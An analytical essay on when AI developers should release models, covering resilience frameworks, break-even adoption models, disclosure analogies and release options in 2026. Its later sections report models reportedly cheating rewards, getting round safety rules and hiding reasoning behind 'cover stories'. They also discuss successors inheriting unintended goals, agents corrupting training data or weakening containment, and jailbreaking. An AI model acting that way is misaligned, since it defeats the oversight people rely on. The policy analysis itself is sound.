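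| | What it covers | Examples for cyberattacks | Examples for chemical or biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | Dependence on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Population health; access to dangerous materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Ability to respond and recover straight after a shock | Number of security professionals; how quickly people install fixes | Emergency services; stockpiles of medicines |
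| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the danger over the longer term | Training of new specialists; security standards for vital infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term emergency planning |

The framework includes public understanding of AI as one of many indicators of adaptive capacity. Most of the others depend on money, staff and equipment, and a country whose public understands AI well may still lack all three.

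The indicators are difficult to turn into a score. Assessors have to decide how much each indicator matters, with little experience of major AI-related shocks to guide them. The indicators can also overlap. A weak hospital system, for example, makes a country both more vulnerable to an attack and slower to recover from one. Gandhi and colleagues add that choosing which risks to include is partly a matter of values, so they want affected communities to help choose.

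They left out the danger that people might lose control of advanced AI, because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess how well a society could deal with it. That was reasonable in 2025, but the Hugging Face incident a year later was a small version of that danger. A new edition could at least assess whether a country has someone responsible for handling such an incident, whether that person can reach the developer at any hour, and whether they have ever rehearsed.

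The framework also assesses only one moment, so it can't show whether society has adapted. To test that, researchers would need to repeat the assessment every year or so and compare the results with what AI models could do at the time. Hospitals that cut the time they take to install urgent fixes from thirty days to fifteen have improved, but they are further behind if the time attackers need has meanwhile fallen from a month to a day. With scores for many countries, researchers could also check whether the countries where people had used AI most had improved fastest. That comparison would be closer to a control group than any of the evidence so far, although richer countries would probably use AI more and improve faster anyway.

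### Whether slow diffusion gives society time

Slow adaptation matters less if AI itself changes society slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that it will in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products. Each stage can only move so fast, so a better model does not immediately change the economy. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. They also want governments to make resilience their main protection against catastrophe. They think drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

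Altman came to accept part of this view in August 2026, when he admitted that he had been wrong about the speed of disruption. Windows Central quoted him as saying that "the economy just has so much inertia". In the Chinese transcript published as 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), he said that Codex, OpenAI's software agent, should have completely changed how he used a computer, but he still clicked through his email and worked down a to-do list, as he had for twenty years. Altman has a commercial interest in predicting rapid change, which makes his admission more convincing.

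Since ChatGPT's release, AI has spread slowly through companies and public institutions but quickly among individuals. The share of American parents using AI rose from 54 percent to 72 percent in one year, according to RAND, and most students began using it before their schools had written any rules. The inertia that keeps a school from buying AI software also keeps it from rewriting its exams, so it delays the school's response to AI at least as much as the problems AI causes. Slow adoption helps more with jobs, because employers usually have to reorganise their work before they can replace many people, but the extra years help workers only if somebody uses that time to train them.

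The TechRadar column *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* raises the opposite worry, that society will never have a moment to take stock and adjust as long as new models appear every quarter. That overstates the problem, because a school can write a sensible rule about homework without studying every new model. The worry is more justified in computer security, where each model may be able to attack something the last one could not.

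AI companies can also avoid most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe when they use their own models to do AI research. They don't have to persuade a customer, sign a contract or wait for a regulator. If the models make the research faster, the next models arrive sooner, even if everyone else adopts the current ones slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most important early sign of a rapid jump in capability. Language models largely drafted the RAND report under the direction of human researchers. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect human-level AI within one to four years. The report warns that if they are right, much of the preparation it recommends may come too late.

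Expert forecasts show how long the use of AI could lag behind its capability. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The exact years are unreliable, since different wording can shift the answers by a decade or more, but many researchers evidently expect the economy to take much longer to use such machines than developers take to build them. That supports the slow-diffusion view, though it would be much less reassuring if these machines could do serious harm before most companies had found a use for them.

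Internal research is also limited by the time and computing power that experiments take, and Altman's inbox suggests that people inside AI companies have stubborn habits too. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden takeoff altogether. It is harder for them to explain how a system can cause trouble without any diffusion. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was not on sale, and nobody outside OpenAI had decided to adopt it.

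For dangers of this kind, society needs to know how much of AI research is automated. The public has learned a good deal about AI's effects on homework and email from four years of using chatbots, but very little about its role in AI research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance on signs that would make them revise their plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, or a system completing a several-week software project on its own. Outsiders can test a released model on software projects, but only the developers can reliably measure how much of their own research AI has taken over. They may hesitate to publish the figures, because these could help a competitor or attract a regulator.

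## When early release gains more preparation than it costs

Releasing AI early can help people prepare faster by giving them more to learn from, but it can also leave them less time to prepare. If schools prepare twice as fast because their pupils already use chatbots, they will be better prepared even if they lose a third of their time, but worse prepared if they lose two-thirds. In general, early release leaves people better prepared if their preparation speeds up by a larger factor than their time shrinks.

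### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a dangerous kind of AI would arrive in *T* years without release, and that release brings it *s* years nearer. Society prepares at a rate of *r* units a year without release and *q* units a year with it. A unit could be any useful piece of preparation, such as a hospital that can install urgent software fixes within a day. When the danger arrives, society has completed *r* × *T* units without release, or *q* × (*T* − *s*) units with it. Release therefore helps only if:

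*q*/*r* > *T*/(*T* − *s*)

Nobody has measured *r* or *q* for AI, so the following calculation is only an illustration. In 2023, Scott Alexander quoted forecasts on Astral Codex Ten in which the expected wait for superintelligence had fallen from twenty years to eight. If releases caused the whole change, preparation would have to run more than 2.5 times as fast to make up for the lost time. If releases caused only three of the twelve lost years, preparation would have to run about 18 percent faster (20/17).

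The lower figure is probably more accurate. Alexander thought the forecast had moved too far, and some of the change reflected research that companies might have done without releasing anything.

The same delay or loss matters more when less time remains. The table shows how many times as fast preparation must run for a release to break even:

| Years until the danger, without release | Release costs one year | Release costs three years |
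|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Modest lessons can justify losing a year of preparation if a weak model is released twenty years before dangerous ones arrive, but the lessons have to be much better if the release comes only five years before. Later releases may well provide better lessons, because stronger models are more like the dangerous ones, but a good record with early releases doesn't show that later ones will also be worthwhile.

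Early release speeds up some kinds of preparation more than others. A bank's fraud team may learn within weeks from the scams its customers report, but the European Union needed more than five years to negotiate its AI Act and phase in the rules. When a task takes a fixed number of years, early release can improve the result but mostly leaves less time to finish it.

### Lessons that expire, harm on the way and late starts

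The formula assumes that every unit of preparation is equally useful against the final danger. Suppose that everything people would have done anyway remains useful, but only half of the extra work prompted by release applies to stronger systems. If release shortens the twenty years by three, preparation has to run 1.35 times as fast as it would without release, up from 1.18. If release shortens them by twelve, the figure rises from 2.5 to 4. If only a tenth of the extra work carries over, the figures are about 2.8 for a three-year loss and 16 for a twelve-year loss.

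The formula also leaves out the harms and benefits that come before the danger arrives. Banks may learn to recognise a new kind of fraud because criminals used a released model to rob some of their customers. The same model may also help millions of other people at work. A judgement of the whole release has to count both, and the people who bear the losses may not be those who get the benefits.

Society doesn't necessarily start preparing as soon as a technology is released. If it acts only after a shock, it makes little use of the years before it. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it appears, from proactive adaptation, which anticipates it. They point out that deliberate measures such as speed limits and road safety campaigns, along with greater caution by pedestrians, have reduced pedestrian deaths.

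If a society starts preparing only after a first frightening incident, the time between that incident and the danger matters more than the total time before the danger arrives. Suppose that without release, the incident happens in year 18 and the danger arrives in year 20, which leaves people two years to prepare. If release moves the incident to year 5 and the danger to year 17, they have twelve years, even though the danger comes sooner. But if release brings both forward by three years, they still have only two years, and if it brings the danger forward by more than the incident, they have less than that.

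An early scare might be useful in this way if release produces it much sooner than testing or internal use would have.

### A model in which waiting brings knowledge

Two economic models cover the choice more fully. They are about adoption (how widely people use a technology), but a developer's release makes much of that adoption possible.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be very harmful. Daron Acemoglu had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, according to Business & Finance. The model makes clear what else someone has to believe for slower adoption to be the better choice:

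1. Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster.
2. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or widespread cyberattacks. An imaginary planner, who wants the best result for society as a whole, starts with a probability *µ* that it will.
3. If the disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage. The more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage.
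4. Some of those sectors can't return to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest secondary schools as an example, because it may be impossible to remove chatbots from them even if they turn out to harm learning.
5. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming.

The planner adopts the technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds *µ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*. Here *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one, *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and *L* is what the sector would then lose, including future damage. As years pass without a disaster, *µ* falls and the gain from the better technology grows, so the planner adopts it in one sector after another, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

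In the main example, the planner initially puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it takes twenty years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent.

With these numbers, the planner's estimate falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after twenty years without a disaster. The formula implies that even the least vulnerable sector should wait about eighteen years, and that full adoption across the economy takes about forty years. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost sixty years.

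A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, but only if the damage it could do is large. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices only a small part of them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for instance, might profit from AI-made disinformation that harms democracy, and so be among the first to adopt the technology, even though the planner would have made its sector wait longest. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely but bars the others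 until people know more.

The long delays depend on the assumption that the planner learns about the technology's dangers as time passes, and that wider use doesn't reveal them any sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption partly for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In their conclusion, they accept that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk, and that either possibility could change the best policy.

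### A model in which knowledge comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, takes the opposite view of learning. His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this rises in proportion to use, from zero with no use to certainty with full use. The planner then decides what to do in the second period.

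Suppose that full use brings benefits worth 1 in each period, and that harmful AI also does damage worth 4. The planner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI is harmful and gives the second period 90 percent as much weight as the first. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. In the first period, the planner expects to gain 1 and lose 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The expected result is a loss of 0.2.
2. Full use reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, and the planner can reverse adoption, people stop using it and suffer no further damage.
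3. There is a 70 percent chance that AI is safe. In that case people go on using it, which adds 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to the expected value.
4. The total is 0.63 − 0.2 = 0.43, so full use is better than none.

A planner who couldn't learn anything would refuse to adopt AI if the chance of harm was above 25 percent. With these numbers, learning from use makes adoption worthwhile until the chance reaches about 39 percent.

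But the example changes if the planner can keep AI off the market for one period and test it in a laboratory. If the tests are certain to reveal any harm, waiting is worth 0.63, compared with 0.43 for release, because nobody suffers the first period's damage. Release is better only if the tests would miss a real harm more than about a quarter of the time. Someone who wants to release a model to learn about it therefore has to explain why tests would not work well enough.

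The case for early release is also weaker when adoption can't be reversed. If the benefits and damage in the example stay the same but adoption is irreversible, the planner should not use AI at all in the first period when the chance of harm is 30 percent. At 26 percent, the planner should use it at a little under half of full scale, because a partial trial can reveal harm without exposing everyone to it. At 20 percent, the planner should use it at about 69 percent of full scale, whereas a planner who couldn't learn would adopt it fully.

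Gans summarizes how the chance to learn changes the first-period decision, compared with having no way to learn:

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt sooner | An optimist waits; a pessimist may adopt sooner |
| From laboratory tests | No change | An optimist waits; a pessimist makes no change |

An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI without learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

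### Where the two models part

In both models, irreversible adoption is a reason for caution. The models differ mainly in whether people have to use AI to discover its harms. If Gans's planner could learn from laboratory tests, early use would add no information, and an optimist would have a reason to wait when adoption is irreversible, much as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If Acemoglu and Lensman's planner could learn only from use, waiting would reveal nothing, and at least a small trial might be worthwhile.

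Gans argues that laboratory tests can find AI's direct effects but not those that emerge as people change their behaviour. Testers can check whether a chatbot writes a good essay, but they can't easily find out whether pupils will lose interest in writing, or whether a personal AI tutor will, over several years, teach them more than they have lost. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* adds that misinformation and job losses are also hard to assess without real use.

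By contrast, evaluators can test a model's ability to break into computers before anyone outside the developer has used it. They may miss some ways of using that ability, but waiting for criminals to find them is dangerous, and the damage may be hard to undo because nobody can make stolen files secret again. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions fit this danger better, provided somebody is doing the tests, because people would learn very little just by waiting if nobody examined the unreleased model.

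Neither model allows for the possibility that wider use of AI makes a more capable version arrive sooner, which is the main downside of early release in the break-even calculation. If release attracts investment that speeds up the next version, Gans's argument for learning from use gets weaker. His model also assumes that the planner acts on bad news immediately, while a real government may have to argue with companies that already depend on the product.

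Preparation can also reduce the need for an early release. Gans gives the example of a digital library with time stamps that nobody can alter, which would help people recognise forged historical documents before AI-made forgeries became common. Suppose defences prepared in advance cut the possible damage in the calculation above from 4 to 2. A planner would then adopt AI in the second period even without knowing whether it was harmful, so knowing by then would be worth 0.27 instead of 0.63. People can start on many such defences before a release, so it makes sense to build them first.

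Learning that a technology is harmful is of little use if people have no alternative to it. Gans points to nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors. He proposes funding several kinds of AI system, including ones few people use. If the most popular kind turns out to be dangerous, a regulator can encourage companies to switch to another instead of asking them to do without.

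### What happens when researchers disclose software flaws

Computer security researchers face a similar choice when they find a flaw in a program, because publishing it informs both the people who can fix it and the people who can exploit it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) studied how publication affected vendors, the companies and groups that produce software. They combined data from CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, and the security website SecurityFocus.

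A study of software vendors found that disclosure made them 137 percent more likely to release a fix, and that immediate disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. Vendors fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones. They responded more slowly to flaws that the CERT Coordination Center had not handled, perhaps because the center had better contacts with vendors and gave them useful analysis. This suggests that warnings work better when they reach the right people in a form they can use.

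Disclosing a flaw can speed up the fix without reducing harm. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to fix a secret flaw and 31 days to fix a published one. Disclosure roughly halves the time without a fix, but more attackers learn about the flaw. If each attacker does the same damage per day, disclosure reduces the harm before the fix only if the number of attackers less than doubles. Even after the fix is released, users remain exposed until they install it.

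Security researchers usually warn a software vendor about a flaw privately before they tell the public, which gives the vendor both time to fix it and a deadline. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* describes how a body such as CERT/CC can set the length of this protected period to influence how fast and how well the vendor writes the fix.

AI researchers borrowed this practice and the arguments for it in the dispute over GPT-2. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that one of two Brown University students who had replicated the model criticised OpenAI for waiting several months, when security researchers often wait only about one. A month is a sensible wait for software because vendors can often write a fix in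 a few weeks, but nobody had a comparable fix for convincing machine-written text.

### Why AI may be harder to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps defenders most when they don't already know about the danger, an effective defence exists, and people can spread it easily. It helps attackers most when they could use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Different parts of a publication help different attackers. A research paper may be enough for a skilled team, while someone without the money to train a model gains more from the trained weights.

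Early disclosure works unusually well for software because a fix can remove a flaw completely and an automatic update can deliver it to millions of computers. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system with one that had no master key. The case for early disclosure is weaker still in nuclear research, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps someone make a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

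Shevlane and Dafoe think AI will often be harder to defend against than a software flaw because it interferes with how people deal with one another. They describe criminals who impersonated a chief executive over the telephone with an artificial voice, a fraud that worked because people recognise one another by voice. An employee can learn to call back before sending money, but everyone can't acquire that habit overnight through a software update, and people would lose something useful if they stopped trusting familiar voices altogether.

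Software that detects AI-generated material may not solve the problem. Researchers took the output of Grover, a system that writes fake news, and removed the articles that a detector could spot. The remaining articles were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many new examples. A telephone company might have to monitor private calls to detect fake voices, and it would sometimes flag real people as fakes. Defenders may also gain little from publication, because a company as large as Facebook already employs many AI researchers and could discover much of the same knowledge itself.

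On these grounds, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that people could misuse will often harm security more than it helps. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and suggest that researchers ask what they would want everyone in the field to do.

Their conclusion is persuasive for impersonation and fraud, but they wrote before AI models became good at finding flaws in software. The comparison with computer security fits that use better, because defenders can fix the flaws a model finds. But releasing such a model, unlike publishing a single flaw, lets attackers look for new flaws in any program they choose, and vendors may have to write thousands of fixes at once. The 29 days in Arora and colleagues' study therefore can't be used to estimate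 how quickly defenders would respond.

### When to release and when to wait

Early release is most likely to gain more preparation than it costs when the following are true:

- People can discover the harm only through ordinary use, and testers have already looked for the harms they can find without it.
- The early damage is small, and the developer or users can reverse it.
- Someone is watching for problems and can turn what they learn into a defence before the next model arrives.
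- Much of that defence will still work against stronger models.
- The release does little to help competitors raise money or build more capable systems.

A modest chatbot for schools could meet most of these conditions. Teachers need to see how real pupils use it, and a school can usually stop using it after a term. The case for early release is weaker if its success persuades investors to fund a much more powerful model, or if nobody compares pupils who used the chatbot with those who didn't.

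Delay makes more sense for a model that can break into poorly defended computers. Evaluators can measure much of the danger in advance, and criminals could use the model before defenders install the necessary fixes. Waiting is also better when a release would make the next dangerous model arrive much sooner, unless the release would speed up preparation enough to make up for the lost time.

But delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. If society does nothing until a model comes out, *r* is zero and waiting another year adds no preparation. A developer that holds back a model should therefore be able to name the work it is waiting for, such as fixing the flaws the model has found, and the people doing it. It also needs some reason to think that a competitor won't release a similar model before that work is done.

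Developers can't always make a separate release decision for each use of a technology. People may be able to use the same general-purpose model to tutor a child or to attack a hospital, so a developer that wants people to learn from the first use without enabling the second has to limit what the model will do or who can use it.

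## Public release, restricted access or disclosure alone

By 2026, a developer that decided not to release its best model usually kept using it internally. Withholding the model kept it from everyone outside the company, including criminals, but the developer could still use it to help build the next one.

### When the alternative is internal deployment

Anthropic began using a first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes post by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The public had no model of that class until June.

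By November, the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to have had unreleased models far more powerful than their products. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, attributed this claim to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

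Delays of several months before release are not new, as Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude showed, but each month now brings more progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic would make as much progress during a four-month delay as it previously made in eight months.

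The break-even condition assumes that delaying release saves time. But the delay saves much less time if the developer spends it using the model to build a successor, and meanwhile nobody outside can learn from the model. The main reasons to withhold the model are then to keep it from people who would misuse it and rivals who would copy it.

AI Futures Notes goes further and argues that a safety check before public release may come too late. A company uses each model to help develop a stronger one. If a model with unintended goals takes over that research, its successors may have those goals too. By the time the company is deciding whether to release a system that could seize power, the damage may have been done several generations earlier. The post therefore tentatively recommends against delaying public deployment without also slowing development and internal deployment.

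Many legal duties nevertheless begin at release. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a transparency report, including assessments of catastrophic risk, before releasing a frontier model to the public. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from the start of 2027. AI Futures Notes raises the concern that such duties widen the gap by delaying release.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow anyway. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he points out that a release takes work that internal research doesn't need, such as arranging secure hosting with cloud companies and training the model to design slides. A release that visibly replaces another group of workers might also provoke a strong government reaction. And a company that expects to build superintelligence soon gains relatively little from selling its current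 model. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked investor letter. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026.

That figure comes from an investment fund, not from Anthropic, and Patel's prediction has not come true yet. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it still has a strong reason to sell good models. His argument is about a time when a company no longer needs that income to fund its research.

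### General release

General release lets the most people learn from a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Mowshowitz's *AI #172* described as a Mythos-class model with strong safeguards. People outside the company could then find out what such a model was like to work with, which test scores often don't show. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that year, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* judged it intelligent but less useful than before in many ways.

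General access also brings in defenders whom developers would not have thought to invite. In October a group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser, then claimed a $250,000 reward for reporting it. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #190* that the work took six days and that luckily it was the good guys this time. Criminals with the same subscription could have built the same attack and kept it secret.

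Rivals also gain from a public release, because they can use the model in their own research or train another model on its answers, a method known as distillation. AI Futures Notes calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public deployment, because it speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's lead. It tentatively holds that the benefits are still greater.

### Restricted access for defenders

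In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could strengthen their computer security. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in October, after a critic accused Anthropic of caring only about winning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had finished training the model in February but that its safeguards against cyberattacks were not ready, so the public had to wait until June. He said the four-month delay gave many companies a chance to prepare for AI that is good at hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) lists the delay first among the decisions Amodei cited in defending the company's record.

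For software flaws, a scheme like this could provide much of the defensive benefit of a general release, because a few companies write the software that most people use. Attackers get no new tool unless somebody steals the model. To judge how well the scheme worked, outsiders would need to know how many serious flaws the partners fixed before June and how many users had installed the fixes by then.

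But restricted access does little to prepare anyone except the partners. A school or a town council learns only what the partners choose to publish. AI Futures Notes guesses that a limited deployment misses most of the benefits of a public one, and would rather Anthropic had released Mythos soon after training it. The post considers a more ambitious version of restricted access, in which developers always keep the public several steps behind to give defenders the largest possible head start. This would take great discipline and a lot of money. If somebody then released a much stronger model, society would face a sudden jump it had not prepared for.

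The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the caution is mostly advertising. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that has continued since OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. The events fit his description, but they would also fit a developer that sincerely feared a model, used the delay to reduce the danger and then released it. Amodei says the delay probably used up a large part of a lead of several months. That would be a lot to give up for publicity, although the estimate is his own.

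### Releasing a model without its dangerous functions

Developers can also release a model to everyone but block some of what it can do. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, keeping its most advanced cyber functions from ordinary users. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous questions and answers. People can then get used to a powerful model at work or school without having access to its most dangerous abilities.

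How well refusals make a public release safer depends on the danger. AI Futures Notes suggests that biological weapons are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that a developer can refuse requests about them without hurting many defenders, because few people need detailed help with a dangerous virus. In computer security, attackers and defenders ask much the same questions, so refusing to help attackers usually blocks defenders too. A developer can reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders the full model, which combines a general release with restricted access.

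Blocks can also fail, because a determined user may keep rewording a request until the model complies, which is called jailbreaking. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* and Mills both describe a narrower option that some people inside the companies favour. Companies would keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders access only through particular products for business, science or mathematics. A product that only checks mathematical proofs is much less useful to a criminal than a general chatbot, but the public also learns much less from it.

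### Disclosure without access

A developer can instead publish what it knows about a model and let nobody outside use it. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish long risk reports. Mowshowitz, who reads them closely, says they often contain information that is embarrassing for the companies or very alarming. He also doubts that any legal requirement could stop a company from writing a report that meets the rules and reveals little. Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concludes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments have to do more.

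Outside evaluators can look at what a developer would rather leave out. In September Anthropic promised to let some of them work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI followed. According to Mowshowitz, neither has fully kept the promise, because both have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and awkward to provide.

METR's study of Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. Its researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that many people shortened their forecasts after the study found that progress had doubled in speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, now treats rapid self-improvement beginning in 2027 as his main scenario, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "material risk" of AI takeover within six to twelve months. These forecasters changed their minds after reading about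 powerful AI, although Sutskever thinks people have to see it before they take it seriously. But they already followed the field closely, and a legislator might need more than a report.

Hyperdimensional says that Anthropic removed a good deal of data from the public version of the study, which made the result hard to check, and that some of the faster progress may simply reflect faster spending on computing power. Publishing the study helped outsiders more than withholding it would have, but it didn't let them repeat the work.

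OpenAI has tried publishing a measure of its own progress. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released an essay called "Perplexity and Intelligence", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a sceptical account of the Axios story. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI published figures for its base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. Pachocki also called for "common limits" across the industry, which developers would exceed only once they understood well enough how their models behave.

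Companies could agree on limits more easily if they all reported a single number in the same way, but they can compare perplexity only if they test their models on the same text. A base model's score also doesn't reflect later training, such as reinforcement learning, which Mills's sources named as one of the main causes of recent gains. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable.

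Publishing progress may make a race more dangerous, as it sometimes does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. It may also help companies trust an agreement to slow down, by letting them check that others are complying. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether such an agreement exists.

### The options compared

| Option and example | What the public learns | What defenders gain | What attackers and rivals gain | Effect on pace |
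|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | How the model behaves in ordinary use | Anyone can use it to find and fix flaws | Attackers can try to get round the safeguards; rivals can use the model or copy its answers | Income and rivals' research speed things up; the work of releasing takes some time away from research |
| Restricted access (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Little beyond what the developer and its partners publish | Chosen defenders get a head start | Very little, unless somebody steals the model | Rivals get less help; the developer's own research continues |
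| Dangerous functions held back (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | A lot, except about the blocked functions | Help with ordinary work, but less with the blocked tasks | Less than from an unrestricted release, if the blocks hold; rivals still see the answers | Much the same as general release |
| Disclosure alone (METR's study of Anthropic, November 2026) | Measured abilities and risks, as far as the developer allows | A warning, but no tool | Rivals learn how far ahead or behind they are | Could support limits or spur rivals on; internal use continues |

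A developer can combine these options, and by November Anthropic was using all four, for different models or at different times. But under any of them, a developer can still use its newest model to build the next one as soon as training ends.

### Patel's proposal

On 2 December 2026, Patel proposed that no model be used to help build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. This was an amendment to a waiting period that Amodei had suggested two days earlier, and it would apply to the whole industry. Patel expects that developers would learn more about making models behave as intended, the public and governments would realize what AI can do, the leading company would find it harder to concentrate power, and rivals would have less reason to race.

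The rule would also slow research. Patel argues that releasing a model takes up time that would otherwise go into building the next one, which is bad for a company in a hurry but good for everyone else. Some months earlier, AI Futures Notes had also said in a footnote that companies should ideally release any model nearly or fully capable of automating AI research before using it for that purpose.

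Patel wants developers to take the time before release to make a model honest and to build safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks. He also accepts that the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up while American companies waited. His example is Anthropic, which under his rule could not use its Mythos model for AI research unless the public also had its Fable model.

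The strongest opposition comes from people who think the best models will never be safe to release. Mills's sources said that the newest models were hard, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Models trained by reinforcement learning had become better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting round safety rules. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story". Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models internal, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

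These accounts come from anonymous employees, who disagreed about whether the problems could be solved. But neither company denied in its reply that the models existed or were hard to control. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training.

Patel responds that a model too dangerous to release to the public is far too dangerous to build its successor. He compares keeping it for internal research to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a weapon, they can't catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data or weakening the barriers meant to contain that model.

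This is a good reply to anyone who distrusts a model because it hides its reasoning, since a model that deceives its monitors is at least as worrying in a data centre, where it works on its successor, as on a customer's laptop. The reply is less convincing to people who mainly fear what a customer might ask the model to do.

### Whether safety for the public is part of safety for building successors

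Patel supports his reply with the more general claim that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor. If so, a company would lose little by solving the release problems first.

A model can be safe for internal research but unsafe for public release, or the reverse. A model that does whatever its user asks and hides nothing would be dangerous in public, because some users would ask for weapons, but a careful research team might use it with little trouble. A model that refuses every dangerous request but secretly tries to pass on its own goals to its successors could serve the public for months without an incident and still be a disaster in AI research. The second example supports Patel's view that research is the more dangerous use, while the first shows that making a model safe for the public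 can require work that internal research doesn't.

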